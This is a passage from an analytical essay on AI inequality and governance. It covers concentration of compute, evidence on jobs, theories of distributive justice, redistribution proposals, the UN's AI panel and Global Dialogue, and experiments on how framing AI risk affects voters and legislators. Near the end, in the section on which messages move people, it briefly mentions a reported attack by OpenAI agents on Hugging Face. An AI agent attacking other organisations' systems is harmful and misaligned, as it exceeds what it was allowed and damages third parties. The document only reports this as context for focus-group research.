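One dispute is between workers and owners. A firm that replaces ten clerks with software stops paying ten wages and keeps some of the savings as profit. Its customers may get lower prices and the clerks may find better jobs, but nothing guarantees either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, cites an extreme scenario in its first report in which output rises about tenfold but real wages fall sharply. In that scenario, labour's share of income drops from around 60 percent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 percent of tasks.

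Rich and poor countries are also at odds. A clinic in Malawi might get an excellent diagnostic tool from an American company, but the fees would go to America, and the company could raise the price or withdraw the product. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for emerging technologies, said in a United Nations press release that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

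The contractors in Kenya who filtered chatbot output and the families near the Memphis data centre have claims under the accountability framing, but the distributive complaint also covers cases where nobody broke the law. A data centre can have every permit it needs and still strain a town's water supply while its profits go elsewhere. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker conclude in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few resource-rich actors collect the benefits. They relied on a literature review and six interviews and say the harms are hard to quantify, so their work is better evidence that the pattern exists than of its size.

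The remaining dispute is about who makes decisions about AI. The scientific panel reports that private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, which left many decisions about training data, safeguards and release to their managers. Governments also have unequal influence. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 finding that 118 countries took part in no major AI governance initiative, while only seven, all developed, took part in every one.

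Anyone who wants to reduce "AI inequality" has to choose which gap to close first, because the people on the losing side of these disputes do not always want the same thing. If AI makes legal advice cheap, a tenant in Lagos gains but a solicitor in London loses. A new data centre in a poor country might provide compute for its universities but cause power cuts in its villages.

### Who owns the compute

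In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the scientific panel. China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

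The American share may still be growing. The Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports an October estimate by Epoch AI that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the performance, because it relies on weaker chips and faces export controls. Epoch AI based its estimates mainly on customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

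Cloud companies rent out much of the compute they own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. A start-up in Nairobi can rent a server in Virginia, so ownership figures are weak evidence of who benefits from AI. They are better evidence of who controls it, because a server's owner can raise the price, and the American government can restrict which customers the owner serves, as it did in November with its rule on remote access to chips.

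### What has happened to jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026). The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

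The figure cannot show how much of the gap is due to AI. A "missing" job is the difference between actual employment and a trend projected from earlier years, so the total depends on which years the researchers choose. Higher interest rates could also have slowed hiring, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic could have been cutting back. April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, and few employers had reorganised their work around it by then. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it can't.

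The scientific panel cites a finding that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions change the technology's effects. That may be right, but the American figure covers one age group and the Danish results are broader, so both patterns could occur in the same country.

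Layoffs that companies blame on AI are easier to count but harder to interpret. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationally in an ordinary month. The scientific panel warns that some of these announcements are "AI washing", or exaggeration about AI. A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that layoffs are due to automation rather than weak sales. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, although few graphic designers who lose their jobs will retrain as electricians.

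Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* summarises a study of 135 countries, which found that jobs in advanced economies are the most exposed to AI. But poorer countries may see disruption before productivity gains, partly because their digital infrastructure is weaker. Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, so it indicates where change might occur, not how many jobs have been lost.

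### Principles for dividing the gains

These figures show inequality, but judging which inequalities are unjust requires a moral principle. The best-known such principle is the difference principle, which John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He argued that they would first protect basic liberties and fair opportunity, then allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off group as much as possible.

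Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, the main institutions that shape people's prospects. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI systems increasingly shape how this structure works, for example when they help to run courts or allocate public services. He concludes that such systems need a justification that citizens could accept, and that their designers must pay particular attention to the worst off. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues turned Rawls's thought experiment into a game. Players who did not know their own position were more likely than players who did to choose an AI assistant that helped whoever was doing worst.

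Derek Parfit described a less strict view, now called prioritarianism. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough gain to someone better off can still outweigh it.

Neither principle settles who should decide. In *Power and AI*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that using power for good ends does not fully justify having it, because it also matters how people exercise it and whether they are the right people to hold it. If a company gave poor countries excellent free models on terms that it alone set, Rawls's worst-off group might benefit, but Lazar's objection would still apply.

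One difficulty in applying these principles to AI is deciding whether they cover a single country or the whole world. Rawls confined the difference principle to a single society, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he limited rich countries' duties to helping poorer ones establish decent institutions. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge extended his reasoning to the whole world. An American government that follows Rawls could tax AI profits and spend all the money at home, whereas one that follows Beitz would have to send much of it abroad.

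The other difficulty is deciding who counts as worst off. The scientific panel notes that the occupations most exposed to AI are unusually well paid. A marketing manager who loses a job suffers a real loss, but is probably still better off than a cleaner who keeps one. Rawls and Parfit would both give the cleaner priority, even though political attention may go to the manager.

### Two policies compared

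Suppose a rich group and a poor group of equal size start with average incomes of 100 and 10. Under policy A, the government lets companies deploy AI as fast as they can. Under policy B, it makes them spend part of their budgets on training and on tools for poorer users, which slows growth but spreads it further.

| | Start | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich group | 100 | 130 | 110 |
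| Poor group | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 110 | 140 | 124 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | 6.91 | 7.17 | 7.34 |
| Income of the worst off | 10 | 10 | 14 |

A has the larger total. B is better for the worst off, so the difference principle favours it. B also has the larger sum of logarithms. This measure gives equal weight to equal percentage gains, so an extra 1 for someone with 10 counts as much as an extra 10 for someone with 100. A prioritarian might use it, but so might a utilitarian who thinks only that extra money benefits people less when they already have plenty.

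The two tests can give different results. If policy A raised the rich group's income above 154, A would have the higher sum of logarithms, but B would still be better under the difference principle, however high that income rose. If the poor group were more than five times as large as the rich group, even total income would be higher under B.

Critics of B can reply that a government could choose A and then tax the rich group. If it took 10 from the rich and gave it to the poor, the rich would have 120 and the poor 20, and both would be better off than under B. This is a good argument for taxes, but only if the government collects them. If the rich can block the tax once the government has chosen A, the poor are left with 10, and their advocates would have been right to insist on B.

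### Taxes, shares and public compute

A tax on the gains is the most direct response to the dispute between workers and owners. Governments may also need the revenue. The scientific panel points out that if AI shifts income from labour to capital, countries that rely on taxing wages could run short, perhaps just as displaced workers need help. But a tax does little for people in other countries, since Malawi, for example, cannot easily tax profits that a company books in California.

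Shared ownership would pay the public automatically as companies grow. A public fund could hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends to everyone, much as Alaska has paid its residents from a fund built on oil money since 1982. OpenAI adopted a private arrangement with a similar purpose in 2019. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In a 2025 reorganisation, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares. The nonprofit now gets more if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if OpenAI earns the enormous profits the cap was designed for.

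Public compute addresses unequal control of AI more than unequal income. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends that countries pool computing resources and expertise to reduce their dependence on the United States and China. Its examples include an EU plan, a Brazilian programme that supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies. Public compute would help a university in Accra train its own model, but it would not directly help a clerk whom that model replaced.

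*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes one way to share benefits between countries. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's yearly output, 1 percent on profits between that level and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent on the next band. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion, and one that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion. Companies might sign because the cost is small unless they become richer than any company in history. For the same reason, the clause would do little about inequality if no company earned such profits.

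### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

None of these measures gives poorer states a say in how AI develops. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies that give them a limited say. The scientific panel, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, produces an annual report that summarises evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year, and its stated aims include closing digital divides. Neither body deals with military AI.

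Each body has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and no more than two panel members may share a nationality. The United States and China therefore have only 10 percent of the panel's seats, although they have 90 percent of the computing power in the largest clusters. However, a panel member's only role is to help assess the evidence.

The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that the United States alone had earlier objected to the wider project, with the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejecting "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China sided with developing countries and warned against "a game of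 the club of wealthy nations".

This position also suits China's interests. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a UN-centred system and equal opportunities to develop AI. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and it criticises export controls, which fall most heavily on Chinese companies. But the case for including poor countries does not depend on China's motives.

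The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. It produced a summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, which according to the United Nations was not a negotiated document. They saw "emerging convergence" on four points:

- AI holds promise for development, provided countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in compute, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
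- Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a network for building AI capacity. He also pressed for a Global Fund for AI, but the Dialogue had no power to create one. A partnerships hub displayed more than 350 voluntary commitments and initiatives.

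Delegates agreed more about access than about how governments should use AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) identifies universal access as the one recurring theme that could lead to commitments. The statement by the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights, while those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. A fairer division of compute between countries could still leave injustice within them, because a government could use its share to watch its own citizens.

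Chatham House concludes that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful for agreeing on technical matters such as shared terms and incident reports. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other main forum, the series of AI summits that reached New Delhi in 2026, still relies on an ad hoc secretariat. The next Dialogue will meet in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will be harder than writing a summary.

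### Objections and replies

Many economists worry that redistribution slows growth. If a government takes much of the profit from successful AI companies, investors may fund fewer of them. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. In the two-policy example, redistribution could be worthwhile even if most of the money were lost. If the government chose policy A and took 20 from the rich group, and only 4 reached the poor, the rich would have 110 and the poor 14, the same as under policy B. If more than a fifth of the money got through, both groups could do better than under B.

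The objection is stronger if redistribution lowers growth year after year. Suppose the poor group's income started at 14 and grew 2 percent a year under policy B, but started at 10 and grew 3 percent a year under policy A. After about 35 years, the poor would be better off under A. This assumes that growth reaches the poor, but under policy A their income initially did not rise at all.

*Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth* (2014), an International Monetary Fund study of many countries by Jonathan Ostry, Andrew Berg and Charalambos Tsangarides, found little sign that redistribution harmed growth except in extreme cases. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's payments had no effect on total employment, though part-time work increased. Existing taxes may also encourage too much automation, which a higher tax on software could correct. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual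 Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at only about 5 percent. None of these researchers studied a tax on frontier AI companies, which can relocate, unlike oil fields.

People who fear catastrophe or misuse object that wider access spreads dangerous capabilities. A model that helps a university in Accra find flaws in its software could also help a criminal there find flaws to exploit. The scientific panel supports part of this objection. It finds that developers can do almost nothing about misuse after releasing a model's weights, which is why open-weight models are so contentious. It also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that poorer countries are especially vulnerable to misuse. Careless sharing could therefore harm the intended beneficiaries.

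One reply is that governments can share the benefits without sharing the capability. They can distribute cash, medicines and repaired software widely while a few supervised organisations run the most dangerous models. A developer can also offer access through its own servers, where it can monitor for misuse and cut off users responsible for it. These arrangements largely answer the complaint about income, but they worsen the complaint about control because the developer could also cut off an entire country. Advocates who care most about control have to accept some extra risk of misuse, or find a way to give poorer states a say in how the supervised organisations operate.

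The most practical objection is that international funds often fail to attract money. The General Assembly told the UN to support the panel and the Dialogue from existing resources and voluntary donations. The UN lists three foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry as contributors towards inclusive participation in the first Dialogue. Climate finance is a discouraging precedent. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020, but by the OECD's count they reached that figure only in 2022.

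Still, they did eventually reach it, and donors have given tens of billions of dollars to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria since 2002. Donors are more likely to give when they also benefit. The scientific panel suggests that wider access to compute could open new markets for suppliers, and the White House already wants allies to build on American technology. Rivalry between the United States and China could bring poor countries more compute than an appeal to justice would. But the supplier would set the terms, so those countries would gain better access but little additional control.

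## What experiments on voters and legislators show

In an experiment on framing, researchers randomly assign people different definitions of a problem. Without random assignment, a change in opinion is harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about whether AI could destroy humanity. The median estimate of the risk, if nobody impeded AI's development, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The event may well have caused the rise, but people who attend such a talk are unusual, as their starting estimate suggests, and those who found it unconvincing may not have stayed for the second questionnaire.

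In an experiment, a coin toss can decide who reads about extinction and who reads about biased hiring software. With enough readers, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and earlier opinions. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the reading caused the difference. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of texts or polls, but researchers can't randomly assign definitions of the AI problem to governments and see which agencies they create.

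Most participants also read the material because a researcher gave it to them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on persuasion with AI relies on this "enforced exposure". A voter at home can skip an article or read many like it, so the size of an experimental effect is a poor guide to what a real campaign would achieve.

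### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023) avoided that problem in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each email was randomly assigned to tell a story, give expert information, or simply introduce the think tank, and to emphasise either technological competition or ethics. These two emphases roughly match the competition and accountability framings. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

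An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Compared with the plain introduction, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent. The competition and ethics emails did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on the base rate, the share of offices that engaged after a plain introduction. Suppose each type of email went to a third of the offices, about 2,430. With a base rate of 3 percent, the plain introduction would have engaged 73 offices, expert information 93 and stories 98. With a base rate of 30 percent, stories would have engaged about 250 more offices than the plain introduction, instead of 25. The low base rate would also make the tie between expert information and stories less informative,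 because one could have been a fifth more effective than the other without the difference being statistically significant.

Clicks are a weak measure of policy preferences. The person who clicked may have been an aide, or an opponent of regulation who wanted to know what the other side was planning. Clicks also don't reveal what the reader wants to do, so they can't show whether framings shape institutions. The number of clicks could be the same whether legislators who read about China went on to propose subsidies and those who read about Williams proposed audits, or both groups proposed the same bill.

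Research in another field gives some support to the finding about stories. Penn State researchers ran five randomised trials of emails to legislators about substance use. In the first two, a sender's personal story significantly increased clicks on a fact sheet, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*. Adam Zelizer measured an outcome closer to policy than clicks. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes giving legislators in a Southern state information about bills at random and measuring whether their positions changed. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by sending legislators different framings before a vote.

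The emails also went out a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, and there are fewer such states now. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines how partisan divisions arise. If AI has become more partisan since 2021, a frame that attracts one party might now put off the other.

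### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many advocates of the accountability framing think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. The editors of *Nature* made this argument in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes their view). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the argument to poorer countries, accusing wealthy groups in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers.

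Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

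Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the ratings.

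The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant at the 5 percent level after adjustment for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the adjustment about three would look significant by chance even if none were true.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
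|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

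Only one figure in the last four rows shows the fall that would be expected if talk of extinction distracted readers from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance after adjustment. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce this fall. Its figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The paper's title is still a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as a lack of consistent evidence for distraction.

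Respondents in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which would be surprising if they were picturing everyone's death. The equal ratings suggest that few respondents were making the expected-loss calculation that gives extinction priority.

The main limit of the design is that participants did not have to choose between present and long-term dangers. They could rate both 9 out of 10, whereas a government has to divide its staff between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings of risks, petition signatures and, in Study 2, views on AI policy, but they used the ratings to test whether discussion of long-term risks distracts from present ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws the suitably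 modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### Budgets, agencies and legislative time

Institutions could be distracted even if voters are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, says the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis about individuals but do not settle whether distraction affects agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

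In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the institutional version of the distraction argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI. Its second premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

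They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. Companies do respond to present problems that damage their brands. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 because it produced inaccurate and biased pictures. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

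Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and that interest in extinction may even lead people to consider other dangers. They cite what they call suggestive evidence that searches about AI ethics held steady or grew and that organisations working on it kept their funding. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but ineffective against extinction.

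Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to ban superintelligence. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's evidence, some of which is out of date. Newsom signed California's catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, a year after the veto, and President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the paper cites as proof of President Biden's attention to bias and fraud.

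A more serious weakness is that the examples show only that present harms received some attention. According to the distraction argument, those harms would have received more if people had talked less about extinction, and a list of bills cannot refute that. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, as Schiff and Schiff note, so a hearing on frontier models may well displace one on hiring software.

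Researchers could track hearing hours, budgets and job advertisements in legislatures before and after they took up catastrophic risk, and compare the changes with those in similar legislatures that did not take it up. They would also have to examine how agencies define their work, since an agency can change its remit without a change in public opinion, as Britain's AI institute did when it narrowed its remit in 2025.

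### Which messages move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

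Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These themes do not correspond neatly to the four framings. Jobs and inequality both belong to the distributive framing, but jobs came first and inequality was among the weakest. A threat to someone's own job evidently persuades more people than a general complaint about unfairness. When a theme has only three messages, a single message can also shift its average. Much of the poor score for mental health came from one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, and without it the theme's average was about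 zero.

The method gives relative scores. Participants had to pick a favourite even if none of the 18 messages appealed to them, and nobody had to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to jobs with politics, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message can therefore rank first without persuading anyone to write to a representative.

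Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public behind rules that would reduce AI risk. They believe AI poses a danger of extinction, so a result that went against their own main concern is somewhat more credible. But the Seismic Foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, and the researchers chose the wording of all 18 messages.

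The campaigners aim to use familiar harms to win support for measures that also guard against catastrophe. Anger about suicides linked to chatbots, for example, might lead to mandatory testing, independent audits and liability rules. In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners are policy entrepreneurs, who already have a solution and look for a problem to attach it to. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the result might instead be an age limit on chatbots, which would do nothing about misaligned superintelligence.

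Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raise concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that such messages perform badly. Both findings can be right, because raising concern, changing priorities and prompting action are different outcomes, and achieving one does not guarantee the next. For example, a woman might rate the danger to jobs at 8 out of 10 and the danger of extinction at 3, then raise extinction to 4 after reading five alarming headlines. She still ranks jobs first, and she picks the message about jobs when she has to choose. She may then do nothing about either danger because she has no idea what her representative could do.

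Events since October 2025 may also have made extinction easier to take seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Details of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face emerged before the second round. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story, and participants no longer regarded the future dangers as implausible.

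The company did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the participants or the other new wording may explain some of the difference. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people respond to vivid examples would predict the change. If their 18 messages were tested again, jobs might still rank first, but with extinction higher than last.

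In the first round of the focus groups, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government testing, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips and more local control over data centres, and together drew on all four framings. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind China, yet most of those men supported a binding international agreement. For these voters, at least, how they defined the problem had little effect on which remedies they supported. Focus groups are too small to show how common this is.

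### Competition and fairness messages

An older experiment tested how the competition framing affects voters. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, told all respondents that leading analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. One quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead. Another quoted Musk on the danger that a race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

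Respondents rated their agreement with investing more in military AI and with cooperating more with China. The call to stay ahead had little effect on either. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, which GovAI reports as a 27 percent reduction in agreement with military investment. Three articles and two policies gave six chances for an effect to appear, so this result calls for some caution, especially since Hawking's similar warning had no clear effect.

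The experiment could not measure the effect of telling people that a race was beginning, because all participants had already read this, including those who saw no article. The weak effect of the nationalist article therefore does not show that talk of a race is harmless. The experiment did show that many Americans saw no conflict between the two policies, since participants' answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

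Later pollsters asked about the trade-off more directly but did not randomise which argument respondents saw. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that support for oversight ranged from 78 percent under the most popular framing to 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models. That gap may reflect the security argument, or people may like that kind of testing less. To separate the two, a pollster would have to offer everyone the same measure and vary only the reason given for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of regulatory preferences in seven countries, included an experiment, but it varied the features of the rules rather than the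 reasons for them.

An experiment on the distributive framing comes closer to that design. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered the plan for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* in June 2026, with 1,500 participants, and have not posted results. Each participant would watch an educational video about technology that replaces workers, technology that makes workers more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics, and then answer questions about their support for redistribution and AI regulation. Later in the survey, half the participants would read that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that richer households own most of these assets. Questions about taxing capital would follow immediately. The experiment can therefore test whether information about ownership changes support for taxing capital, but not whether it changes support for AI regulation,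 because the questions about regulation come earlier.

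## What surveys of experts and the public show

If people's definitions of the AI problem lead them to want particular institutions, people who rank its harms differently should want different rules. A survey that asks the same people about both can show whether their rankings and preferences are correlated, but without random assignment, a correlation is only weak evidence that the rankings cause the preferences.

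### Choosing between proposals in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

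This was a conjoint experiment, in which a computer combined these features at random. Safety proposals therefore came from governments about as often as innovation proposals did, so if respondents chose safety more often, the aim itself must be the reason.

Respondents chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. In some pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, respondents chose safety about 61 percent of the time. They preferred government over firms and international over national rules by only about 3 points each. Respondents also chose whichever proposal came first on the screen 56 percent of the time, so none of these gaps is very large.

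The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents leaned towards the second option, and brackets mark gaps that could be due to chance.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
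| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Respondents in the two leading AI powers did not share the general preference for international rules. Chinese respondents wanted national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and government. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in a leading country want to protect its position, and that people may accept rules written by firms where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

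The Indian results are also less precise than the sample of 2,060 suggests. Online panels reach few people with little education, so the researchers gave more weight to those they did reach. As a result, at least one Indian respondent counted as much as 17 average ones. Across all countries, 39 percent of respondents failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, although excluding them hardly changed the results.

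### Fear of AI and the choice of regulator

The preference for safety was stronger among respondents who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally. These respondents differed much less from others in their views on who should write the rules and at what level. People who trusted government were more likely to support government rules, and people who were generally willing to give up some sovereignty to solve global problems were more likely to support international rules. Left-right ideology made little difference.

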